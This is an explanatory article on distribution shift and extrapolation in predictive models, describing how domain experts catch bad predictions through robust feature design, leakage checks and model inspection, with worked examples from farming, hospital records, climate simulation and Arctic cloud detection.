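# How domain experts use feature design and model inspection to catch bad predictions on unfamiliar data

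## What is a bad out-of-sample decision, and why do test scores miss it?

A predictive model is a rule, fitted by computer to past cases, that uses measurements to estimate something unknown, such as a patient's risk of kidney injury, a crop's yield or the object in a photograph. Hospitals, banks and farms act on these estimates. A model can do well in testing and still mislead its users later, because they use it in different conditions from those in which its builders collected their data. Domain experts are people who know the field a model serves, such as clinicians, climate scientists or agronomists. They can partly guard against this problem by helping to choose the measurements that go into the model, inspecting what it has learned, and rejecting predictions that make no sense.

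### What a test score measures

A *feature* is a quantity that a model receives as input, such as a patient's temperature or the weight of fertiliser on a hectare of land. To train a model, its builders gather past cases with known outcomes and let an algorithm adjust the model until its outputs come close to those outcomes. A flexible model can achieve this almost entirely by memorising the cases, so the builders keep some back and grade the model on those *held-out* data. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) splits its data, as is common, into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to decide which version to keep, and a test set for the final grade.

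Take an invented example. A farming cooperative has records from several hundred fields whose owners spread between 0 and 100 kg of fertiliser per hectare. Within that range, give or take a little scatter from soil and weather, the yield in tonnes per hectare follows

yield = 2 + 0.03x

where x is the fertiliser in kilograms. The cooperative trains a model on most of the fields and holds back the rest. For a numerical outcome like this one, a usual score is the mean squared error: take the gap between actual yield y and predicted yield ŷ for each of the n held-out fields, square it, and average the squares.

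MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

If predictions for three held-out fields are off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 tonnes, the mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.047. Squaring makes a large miss count heavily, but only if the held-out fields include one.

For yes-or-no outcomes, many studies report AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every patient's estimated risk would not change it.

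A case is *out-of-sample* if it wasn't used in training, as with every held-out field. It is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from conditions that differ from those that produced the training data. A field with 300 kg of fertiliser is both. Ordinary test cases are only out-of-sample, since builders usually pick them at random from the same pool as the training cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting score as a kind of contract that guarantees the model's average performance on future cases from the training distribution, but not on cases from anywhere else.

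An average test score doesn't guarantee much about particular groups of cases. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users.

A bad out-of-sample decision is an action that someone takes based on a wrong prediction about a new case, when knowledge already available in the field gave reason to doubt the prediction. If there was no such reason for doubt, the decision was bad luck. The definition also excludes errors too small to affect what anyone does, such as a forecast that misses by a tenth of a tonne and doesn't change anyone's fertiliser order.

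Models often lose accuracy on data from outside their original dataset. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology. On external data, 81% of them lost accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC. Random guessing scores an AUC of 0.5, so a model that drops from 0.9 to 0.8 loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

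### Two ways for conditions to change

Statisticians write X for the features and Y for the outcome. A *distribution shift* between training and use can change P(X), how often each combination of features occurs, or P(Y|X), how likely each outcome is given the features. It often changes both.

An app that predicts commuting time from the weather and the hour shows the difference. Suppose its training data come from a mild spring, and then it snows. P(X) has shifted because the data include no snow, even though snow affects traffic the same way it always did. If the weather and hour are familiar but the city has closed a bridge, P(Y|X) has shifted because the same inputs now go with a longer journey, and nothing in those inputs looks unusual.

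Medicine has more serious cases. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people had the vaccine. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a real case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a widely sold alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic changed the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alert began to give false alarms. The hospital's clinical AI committee took it out of use in April 2020.

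The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, work through a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, it is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. To divide up such a loss, they write P for the training population, Q for the new one, and S for a population made up of the kinds of people common to both. R_P(x) is the model's average error on people with features x under the old conditions, and R_Q(x) is the same under the new ones. With E for the average over a population, the rise in error is the sum of three brackets:

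[E_S R_P − E_P R_P] + [E_S R_Q − E_S R_P] + [E_Q R_Q − E_S R_Q]

The middle bracket compares errors on the same kinds of people in the two states, so it isolates the change in P(Y|X). Within each outer bracket, the relationship between X and Y stays fixed and only the mix of people changes. To find S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which state a person comes from, then give the most weight to people whose state it cannot guess.

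If the only difference is that Maryland has more people whose outcomes the model already predicted poorly, the model's builders can reweight the West Virginia data. If Maryland has people who are rarely seen in West Virginia, they can survey those people. A large middle bracket is harder to fix, because it requires new outcome data from Maryland or another feature that makes the relationship the same in both states. Proposing that feature takes someone who knows labour markets.

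Missing features are a common cause of such shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that most research has studied shifts in P(X), which dominate in images and language, and far less has studied changes in P(Y|X). For tabular data, it tries to compensate for missing variables whose distribution differs between the two settings. If the COVID-19 model leaves out vaccination status, for example, the vaccine's arrival looks like a change in P(Y|X). Adding that feature turns at least part of the change into a change in P(X), which anyone checking the inputs can see.

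### What models do beyond their data

Suppose a member of the cooperative asks what 300 kg of fertiliser per hectare would bring. No field in the records received close to that amount, so the answer depends on how the chosen type of model extrapolates.

| Fertiliser (kg per hectare) | Linear model (t) | Random forest (t) | Agronomist's expectation (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
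| 100 | 5 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 300 | 11 | about 5 | a plateau or a loss |

A linear model extends its line, so it predicts a yield of 2 + 0.03 × 300 = 11 tonnes per hectare. A farmer who trusts this prediction triples the fertiliser order and expects six extra tonnes per hectare. An agronomist knows that crops can take up only so much fertiliser and that an excess can harm them. If the harvest is 5 tonnes per hectare, the squared error on that field is 36, compared with an average of 0.047 in the three-field test.

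A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training fields into small groups using thresholds, such as "more than 95 kg", and predicts that a new field will have the average yield of its group. A field with 300 kg is grouped with the fields that had nearly 100 kg, so the tree predicts their average yield. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019) explain in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training outcomes, with weights that are never negative and sum to one, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of those outcomes. *Progression* (2024) also finds in simulations that a classical forest predicts constants outside its training data.

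The forest's answer is sensible in the invented example, but forests are not always the cautious choice. Zhang and colleagues forecast real corn yields in Iowa, where better genetics and farming methods have raised harvests for decades. The ceiling hurt the forest's forecasts there because it could not predict a record crop even when the trend pointed to one. Some years were also hotter and drier than anything in the training data. For 2015, the forest's typical error (root mean squared error) was slightly more than 10% above that of plain linear regression. Whether a model should extend the trend beyond its training data or level off depends on how corn yields behave there, which held-out scores from inside the old range do not measure.

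Neural networks are harder to characterize. A network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple bending function called an activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of a ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces joined at bends, and it can follow a curve closely where there are training data to determine the bends. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve x² with networks limited to twelve bends. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the training range from 0.399 to 0.052, almost entirely by placing the bends better. Beyond the last bend, the network's output continues in a straight line while the true curve turns away from it.

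Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of trained ReLU networks become nearly linear almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved, for an idealised two-layer network, that the predictions converge to a line along any direction away from the origin. Such networks can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction, but they fail on squares, cosines and square roots. Networks with other activations fail differently, and do best when the activation resembles the function they have to learn.

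For the farmer at 300 kg, a ReLU network would probably give about the same forecast as the linear model, but less dependably. The slope of its last piece depends on the few fields near 100 kg, and a slope of 0.02 or 0.04 instead of 0.03 changes the forecast to 9 or 13 tonnes. The forecast of a network with the S-shaped tanh activation would eventually level off, but the farm has no records to check that level against.

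The pattern can look different with images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that, as inputs became less familiar, predictions often drifted towards one constant value. That value was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequencies of the classes in the training data. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's internal constants dominate the output. They found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and they studied only shifts in P(X).

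A trained neural network usually follows a fairly regular pattern on unfamiliar data, but its users seldom know in advance what that pattern will be. Beucler and colleagues report that different ways of training networks on the same data led to drastically different predictions out of distribution.

### Equal scores, different models

Suppose one model is the line 2 + 0.03x, and another is a curve that matches it up to 100 kg and then stays flat at 5 tonnes. Both give identical predictions on every held-out field, so testing on those fields cannot distinguish them, however many the cooperative holds back.

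D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that a training procedure can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. The model the builders get then depends on something other than the evidence, which can be as trivial as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting point and other chance steps in training. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test, with 75.9% accuracy and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

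They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a property that the ordinary test doesn't. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the spread grew to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's ordinary score was almost no help in predicting its rank. On brightened photographs, the spread was only 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a test that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, overall accuracy varied little, but two copies typically gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

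Average accuracy on the pixelated photographs was about 20%, so most of the drop in accuracy was common to all 50 copies, and choosing the best seed would not have fixed it. Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but the shared drop has other causes.

One of those other causes is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in the training data, so a model could improve its accuracy by using it, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. *Planning for Mistakes* is referring to such cases when it warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. In underspecified cases, by contrast, a sound model and an unsound one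 fit the data equally well, and nothing in the training procedure favors the sound one.

The same study found this in medical models. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease scored similarly on the ordinary test, but their AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Fifteen versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records also scored similarly. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. This happened because the versions relied to different degrees on when staff ordered tests and which ones they ordered. A clinician would recognise that these patterns reflect hospital routine rather than kidney function and could change with the rota.

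More recent models behave the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model built on a language model, using six random seeds. Word error rates differed across the seeds by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, but by 8.57 points on a different collection, where the seed with the best held-out score did worst. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect the results only through factors such as the order of the training examples and the random switching-off of units during training.

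Epidemic models are a clear example of what an expert can add. In the simplest version, each infected person passes on the disease at rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate that difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, with invented values, β = 0.4 and D = 10 give growth of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 2.3 and D = 0.5. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, so further analysis of those counts can't distinguish them. But the first predicts that about 40% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 1%. An epidemiologist who knows from patients that people stay infectious for days can rule out the second, and D'Amour and colleagues note that the models used to inform policy do include outside knowledge of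 this kind.

They also argue that such constraints don't have to reduce accuracy, since an underspecified problem has more than one good model. In a preliminary test, a version of the kidney model trained without any time stamps matched the original on the ordinary test.

### When an expert can step in

Experts can start guarding against bad predictions before training, by identifying which features will keep their meaning in unfamiliar data, which features are missing, and which reflect the habits of the place where the training data was collected.

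After training and before deployment, the expert can next design stress tests or practise *model introspection*, which in this field means people inspecting what a model has learned, not a model reporting on itself. Introspection takes a few seconds with the linear crop model. Its coefficient of 0.03 implies that every extra kilogram of fertiliser adds 30 kg of grain without limit, and an agronomist can reject that without any data from a field at 300 kg. Researchers also used introspection to discover that a pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Larger models have no single coefficient to read, so inspecting them takes other methods.

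The last chance to catch a bad prediction comes when the model makes one for a particular case. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for disagreement between a model's output and their own judgement, and to keep asking whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. An *override* is an expert's decision to replace the model's output with their own judgement. Of these defences, only an override can respond to a change nobody foresaw, but it depends on the expert paying attention at that moment. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who face too many prompts start dismissing them unread.

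## How can experts design features that hold up when conditions change?

Before training a model, experts can often replace the numbers stored in their data with quantities that change less. A model trained on heart rates stored under a hospital database's code number can break when the hospital buys new software. One trained on a climate simulation's humidity, stored as grams of water per kilogram of air, can break when the climate warms. One trained on satellite measurements of the ground's brightness at several angles can break when the satellite passes over on another day. These failures can happen even if the patients' bodies and the laws of physics work as before.

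### Merging codes that mean the same thing

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston moved its intensive-care records from a system called CareVue to one called MetaVision. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and the other measurements got new codes too.

For years, researchers who trained models on these records could not see the effects of the switch. The public version of the database, MIMIC-III, protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount, so researchers mixed patients from all years in both training and test sets. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) got permission to see the real years. They used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and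 tested them on that year, as a hospital would if it retrained its model annually.

With the raw codes as features, a random forest's AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year, because a tree that sorts patients by item 211 can't do so once that column is empty. The model also couldn't learn to use item 220045 from data collected before the switch, since that column was empty in all of it.

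Nestor and colleagues then used expert knowledge to sort the 181 codes for laboratory tests and vital signs into 68 clinical categories. For example, one category combined the old and new heart-rate codes, and another combined glucose from a finger stick, from serum and from whole blood. Within each category, they converted the values to a common unit and averaged them. The forest's worst drop shrank to 0.06.

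| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, expert categories | Worst drop, raw codes | Worst drop, expert categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM network | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D network | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The two networks in the table process a patient's measurements hour by hour, and GRU-D also has a built-in way to handle missing values. With raw codes, GRU-D was the only model that began to recover after the switch, and it needed about two years of new data. The simpler models did best once they had the expert categories. The same categories also helped with a second task, predicting which patients would stay longer than three days, where the forest's worst drop shrank from 0.10 to 0.03.

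Automatic methods did less well. Principal component analysis compresses many columns into a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Nestor and colleagues kept 68 sums, to match the number of expert categories, and got consistently worse results than with the raw codes. The method cannot identify items 211 and 220045 as both being heart rate, because the two never vary together in the records.

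Another method uses medical knowledge without requiring anyone to sort the codes by hand. Software matches each code's written label to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large standard vocabulary. This partly sustained the performance of logistic regression and GRU-D but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover.

An ordinary test, with the years shuffled together, would have hidden most of the benefit of the expert categories. In that test, the forest scored 0.82 with raw codes and 0.86 with expert categories, a gap of 0.04. When the researchers tested it on future years, the gap averaged 0.09 and was wider in the worst year. A builder who saw only the shuffled scores might reasonably have decided that sorting the codes wasn't worth a clinician's time.

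The evidence comes from one hospital and one software change. The categories fit only that database, so another hospital would need its own, and someone has to extend the mapping whenever new codes appear. Merging codes also discards distinctions that sometimes matter, such as how a nurse measured glucose, although in this case no model's average score got worse.

### Rescaling measurements with physics

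Grouping works when the same quantity has several names. Climate science has a different problem, because a variable keeps the same name while its values move outside the range of the training data.

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells roughly 100 km wide. These cells are too coarse to represent individual storms, so the models need a rule that estimates how storms heat and moisten each column of air. Beucler and colleagues trained neural networks to supply that rule, using detailed simulations of a planet covered entirely by ocean. The training climate was 4 °C colder than a reference climate similar to today's, and the hardest test climate was 4 °C warmer than the reference, a difference of 8 °C between training and test. The researchers replaced the three inputs that shifted visibly with warming.

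The most important was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Air can hold only so much vapour before it is saturated, and that limit rises almost exponentially with temperature, a law known as the Clausius–Clapeyron relation. Relative humidity divides the actual amount by the limit:

RH ≈ (R_v / R_d) × p × q / e_sat(T)

Here q is specific humidity, p is air pressure, and e_sat(T) is the vapour pressure of saturated air at temperature T. The gas constants are R_v = 461 for water vapour and R_d = 287 for dry air, both in joules per kilogram per kelvin.

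Take air at 80% relative humidity and a pressure of 1,000 hPa, close to that at sea level. The saturation pressure is about 23.4 hPa at 20 °C and 37.8 hPa at 28 °C. Solving for q gives

at 20 °C: q ≈ 0.8 × (287/461) × 23.4/1000 ≈ 0.0117, or 11.7 g/kg

at 28 °C: q ≈ 0.8 × (287/461) × 37.8/1000 ≈ 0.0188, or 18.8 g/kg

Two samples of air can both have a relative humidity of 80% while the warmer one contains about 60% more water, at 18.8 g/kg. At 20 °C, even saturated air holds only 14.6 g/kg, so a network trained only on data up to that temperature has never received an input near 18.8 g/kg. If the input is relative humidity instead, the network receives 0.8 for both samples.

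The saturation deficit, q_sat − q, looks similar to relative humidity but would have failed as a feature. It is the amount of vapour that the air could still take up, and in the example it grows from 2.9 to 4.7 g/kg, the same 60% increase. Beucler and colleagues measured how far its distribution moved between the cold and warm climates using the Hellinger distance, which is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for ones that do not overlap. For mid-atmosphere humidity, the distance was 37% for the deficit, compared with 35% for specific humidity and 8% for relative humidity.

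They replaced temperature with plume buoyancy. Storms form when air from near the surface rises and stays warmer, and so lighter, than the air around it. The upward push on it is approximately

B ≈ g × (T_parcel − T) / T

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, T_parcel is the temperature of the rising air and T is that of its surroundings. A parcel that is 2 °C warmer than surroundings at 280 K has a buoyancy of 9.8 × 2/280 = 0.070 m/s². If everything warms by 8 °C and the difference stays at 2 °C, the buoyancy is 0.068 m/s². To estimate T_parcel, the researchers assumed that the rising air conserves its total energy, including the heat that its vapour releases on condensing, and does not mix with its surroundings.

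The third input was the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries up from the surface. Evaporation depends on the wind and on the saturation deficit near the surface, so in the humidity example, the same wind would evaporate about 60% more water at 28 °C than at 20 °C. Although the deficit was a poor replacement for humidity, dividing the flux by it removes this effect and leaves a quantity roughly proportional to the wind speed and the density of the air. The correction works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same law.

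The table gives the mean squared errors (in W² m⁻⁴) of models trained only on the cold ocean planet. Some of the networks were regularised to reduce overfitting to the training data. The methods used were dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a standard scale.

| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold Earth-like planet |
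|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, raw inputs, regularised | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rescaled inputs, regularised | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The raw and rescaled networks had nearly the same error in the cold climate they trained on. In the warm climate, rescaling cut the error from 2,167 to 422, close to the 362 of a raw-input network trained on the warm climate. The raw network's error in the warm climate grew the longer it trained on the cold one. Regularisation without the physics-based rescaling made the results worse.

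The last column covers a change other than warming. The Earth-like planet is as cold as the training planet but has continents and seasons. Plain linear regression had an error of 242, lower than both the raw network and the rescaled one, and only the combination of rescaling and regularisation did better. When the models were trained on the warm ocean planet, even that combination did worse than linear regression, with an error of 567 against 507. The researchers had chosen their features to cancel the effects of warming, and those features gave much less protection against continents. Experts therefore need some idea of which change to expect when they design a feature.

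Not every form of physical knowledge helps. In *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) built networks that conserved mass and energy almost exactly. In the tropics of a climate 4 °C warmer than the training climate, networks still overestimated by a factor of five how much storms moisten the air. Conservation laws restrict how the outputs add up, but they don't bring the inputs any closer to the training range.

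Beucler and colleagues found the right features by trial and error. They recommend first checking that a candidate feature's distribution matches across climates, then testing it in a linear model, which takes little compute, and only then training a network. The later tests are needed because a feature can match closely in one region and still fail elsewhere. Subtracting the surface temperature from the temperature at each height aligned the lower atmosphere better than buoyancy did, but it failed higher up, where temperatures hardly follow the surface, and it made predictions worse in the middle latitudes. The order of the tests also mattered. Replacing temperature alone seemed to do harm, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers had also replaced humidity.

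### Why the form of an input matters

Temperature and specific humidity together give a network the information it needs to work out relative humidity. Within the training range, the network does work out something equivalent, which is why the scores on the cold planet were so close. The difficulty starts outside that range, where Xu and colleagues showed that a ReLU network soon extrapolates in a straight line.

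One proposal is to split the task. Suppose the true relationship is f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is curved and g is close to linear. If an expert supplies h as a feature, the network only has to learn g, and a straight line is then the right way to extrapolate from the training data.

The farming cooperative's model can illustrate this. Suppose its agronomist knows from trials elsewhere that the crop can use at most about 120 kg of fertiliser per hectare. She replaces the amount spread, x, with the usable amount:

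u = min(x, 120)

The fitted line becomes yield = 2 + 0.03u. For 300 kg, it predicts 2 + 0.03 × 120 = 5.6 tonnes instead of 11. If the harvest is 5 tonnes, the error is 0.6 tonnes instead of 6. The cooperative's records stop at 100 kg and cannot confirm the ceiling, so the accuracy of the prediction for 300 kg depends on the agronomist's figure of 120.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a problem from physics, predicting how objects move under each other's gravity. The acceleration of object u is

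a_u = C × Σ m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³

where C is a constant, m_v is the mass of another object, x_u and x_v are the positions, and the sum runs over all the other objects. One set of networks received masses, positions and velocities. Another also received the fraction inside the sum, worked out for every pair of objects. This feature contains nothing that the networks could not have computed from the other inputs, but it leaves them with little to do except add and scale. It made only a modest difference on masses and distances like those in training, and it greatly reduced the errors on unfamiliar ones.

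The proof behind this covers a simpler task, finding the largest number of connections any point in a network has. It also assumes an idealised, infinitely wide neural network. Support for the gravity example comes from experiments. The theory also requires varied training data. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, some combinations of features are missing, and the neural network may extrapolate wrongly even when the remaining task is linear.

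Relative humidity helps mainly by bringing unfamiliar cases back into the range of the training data, so the network has to extrapolate less. This is another method that Xu and colleagues mention. Plume buoyancy partly does the same, and its formula also performs part of the nonlinear calculation that the network would otherwise have to learn.

### A case where three features did most of the work

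With good enough features, the model can be very simple. Arctic clouds are hard to see from space because they are about as cold and bright as the snow beneath them. NASA's Terra satellite carries a camera system called MISR that photographs each place from nine angles. MISR's standard algorithm looked for clouds by matching their shapes across three angles, which worked well over dark ocean but badly over snow.

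To detect clouds over the Arctic, a team of statisticians and atmospheric scientists looked for snow rather than clouds. *Arctic Cloud Detection based on Multi-angle and Hyperspectral Satellite Images* (Yu, 2007) describes the three features they chose. The first is the correlation between pictures taken from different angles. The ground looks much the same in each picture, while a high cloud appears over a different spot in each. Correlation fails on smooth ground such as a frozen river, which has no texture to match, so the second feature measures how much the brightness varies within a small area. The third compares brightness at different angles, because clouds scatter sunlight forward and look brighter than snow from that direction. It detects thin clouds that the correlation misses.

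The algorithm classifies a spot as clear if its brightness varies very little, or if the correlation is above 0.75 and the angular contrast is low. The contrast cut-off adapts to each stretch of data within limits the researchers fixed in advance. *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2008) compared the results with 5 million pixels an expert had labelled. The method was 92% accurate and gave an answer everywhere. One of the two existing MISR algorithms was 80% accurate and covered 27% of the area, and the other was 83% accurate and covered 70%.

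The features also changed less over time than the raw data. Yu compared passes over the same place nine days apart. The raw brightness of clear and cloudy pixels shifted from one pass to the next, so a classifier trained on one pass did poorly on another, but the distributions of the three features stayed stable. Because every step has a physical reason, the team could also explain the failures. Poorly aligned pictures lower the correlation and make clear ground look cloudy, and a very smooth cloud looks like ice. Accuracy was only about 70% on a few of the test areas.

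A related study, *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data*, found no such advantage. It combined MISR with a second instrument on the same satellite and trained classifiers on pixels where existing automatic methods agreed. On partly cloudy scenes, the classifier that used raw brightness reached 93.74% and the one that used features reached 93.40%. Labels from automatic methods are easy to produce for new scenes, which may be why stable features mattered less. Stable features are most useful when a model has to work on new data before anyone has labels for it.

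### Features that arrive too late

Unlike the features discussed so far, some of the best predictors in a dataset are not available when the model has to make a real prediction. Training on such information is called *leakage*. Suppose a hospital wants to know after one day which intensive-care patients are likely to die, and its records include the total length of stay and any order to stop active treatment. Both could predict death very well. But nobody knows the length of a stay until it ends, and a doctor may write the order on the third day, after concluding that the patient is dying. Held-out records contain the same entries, so leakage raises the test score, but the model performs much worse in use.

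Column names rarely show that a feature contains information that won't be available at prediction time. An expert finds these leaks by asking when each feature's value enters the record, who enters it, and what prompts them to. For example, a clinician knows that staff assign billing codes after discharge, and that a laboratory may record a test under the time of the blood draw even though the result came back hours later. For laboratory tests like these, the model needs the time of the result.

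Subtler leaks come from the timing of the outcome. If a patient dies in the 25th hour of a stay, measurements from the 24th probably already show that the patient is dying, and a model that uses them is scored as correct even though its warning comes too late to use. Nestor and colleagues therefore included only stays of at least 36 hours and used data from the first 24, which left a gap of at least 12 hours before the death or discharge the models predicted.

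Information can also leak from the test data into the design of the features. Nestor and colleagues used only the training data to calculate the averages and spreads for standardising each measurement. Beucler and colleagues fixed their candidate formulas in advance, ranked them by how well they carried over to the middle climate, and kept the warmest climate as an independent check.

Hospital routines pose a different problem in D'Amour and colleagues' kidney model. The hour of a blood test is known at prediction time, but what it indicates can change when the routines do. Experts have to check both whether a feature will be available and whether it will still mean the same thing.

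### Features that an expert can read

Experts can't question a feature in this way if they can't tell what it is. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields, including child welfare, surgery and satellite monitoring. In child welfare, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a linear model with more than 400 features. Linear models are usually considered among the easiest to understand, and most of the social workers' confusion and distrust concerned the features rather than the model.

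Zytek and colleagues break legibility down into properties that a builder can check one at a time:

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the user knows | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The user's natural phrasing | "role of child is sibling is FALSE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that the user can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
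| Meaningful | A believable link to the outcome | a missing date of birth that lowers risk |
| Trackable | A clear path back to the raw data | a filled-in value that looks like a real reading |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recalculate the value | "test grade over time", which could be a slope or a difference |

One expert noticed that the model treated a case as much less risky when both parents' birth dates were missing, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. The missing dates plausibly reflect how staff filled in the form, which could change with the next version. The expert could object to the feature because it was readable, and would probably not have noticed it under a name like "x12".

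Trackable features also help with leakage, since an expert who can follow a value back to its source can see when it arose. The satellite engineers had been mistaking values filled in by software for real readings, so they asked for those values to be marked. Surgeons found an average heart rate more useful with the original trace beside it.

Builders can often make features easier to understand by choosing better categories. Child-welfare workers think in terms of infants, toddlers and teenagers, so age bands that follow those stages make more sense to them than bands of equal width. Combining many details into one broad concept also helps, but MIT CSAIL's lecture *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* warns that a single score for "neighbourhood quality" can hide important information.

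The lecture also describes ways to get features from people who don't program. In a system called Flock, volunteers see two examples side by side, such as a painting by Monet and one by Sisley, and say which is which and why. Flock splits their answers into phrases and groups similar ones, and volunteers then turn each group into a question, such as whether the painting contains flowers. The answers to these questions become features, which, according to MIT CSAIL, improved performance over both raw data and machine-made features.

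It is less certain whether legible features make models more robust. The lecture argues that they tend to, because experts leave out inputs with no sensible link to the outcome. Its example compares two models of Californian house prices, one with plain features and one with automatically generated features. Both explained about 85% of the variation, which shows that legibility need not reduce accuracy, but not that it improves robustness. Zytek and colleagues base their list on experience in their projects, not on controlled tests. They found 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, only one of which measured interpretability directly by testing users.

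A feature can also be legible but not robust, or the reverse. The item number 211 is clear to anyone with the codebook, but it still failed in 2008. Plume buoyancy is robust, but only a reader who knows some meteorology can judge it, which is acceptable if a meteorologist will be checking the model.

### Can a network find such features by itself?

Climate scientists arrived at relative humidity and plume buoyancy as features through a good deal of trial and error. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) instead had a network learn stable features, and compared them with the ones experts had designed.

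CERA has two parts. An encoder turns the temperature and humidity of a column of air into a small set of new numbers at each height, and a predictor uses most of those numbers to estimate what storms do. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

total = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × reconstruction + λ₁ × prediction + λ₂ × mismatch

The reconstruction error measures how well a decoder can recover the original inputs from the new numbers. Including it stops the encoder from discarding too much information. The prediction error uses outcomes from the present-day climate only. The mismatch is the earth mover's distance between the new numbers in the present-day climate and those in a climate 4 °C warmer. For one of the new numbers, this distance is computed by sorting the values from each climate, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps. If the weight λ₂ is too large, the encoder can reduce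 the mismatch by giving every column of air nearly the same numbers, which would be useless for prediction.

Liu and O'Gorman report R², the share of variation that a model explains, averaged over five outputs and five random seeds.

| Inputs | Present-day climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature and humidity | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Expert features (relative humidity and buoyancy) | 0.72 | 0.46 |
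| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA did best in both climates. When the researchers switched to the outputs that Beucler and colleagues had used, CERA and the expert features performed about equally well in the warmer climate, but their errors differed. With expert features, the model predicted too little rain throughout the warm tropics. CERA matched the frequency of the most extreme rain, above 300 mm a day, but predicted too little in the range from 40 to 300 mm. It also lost accuracy in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere.

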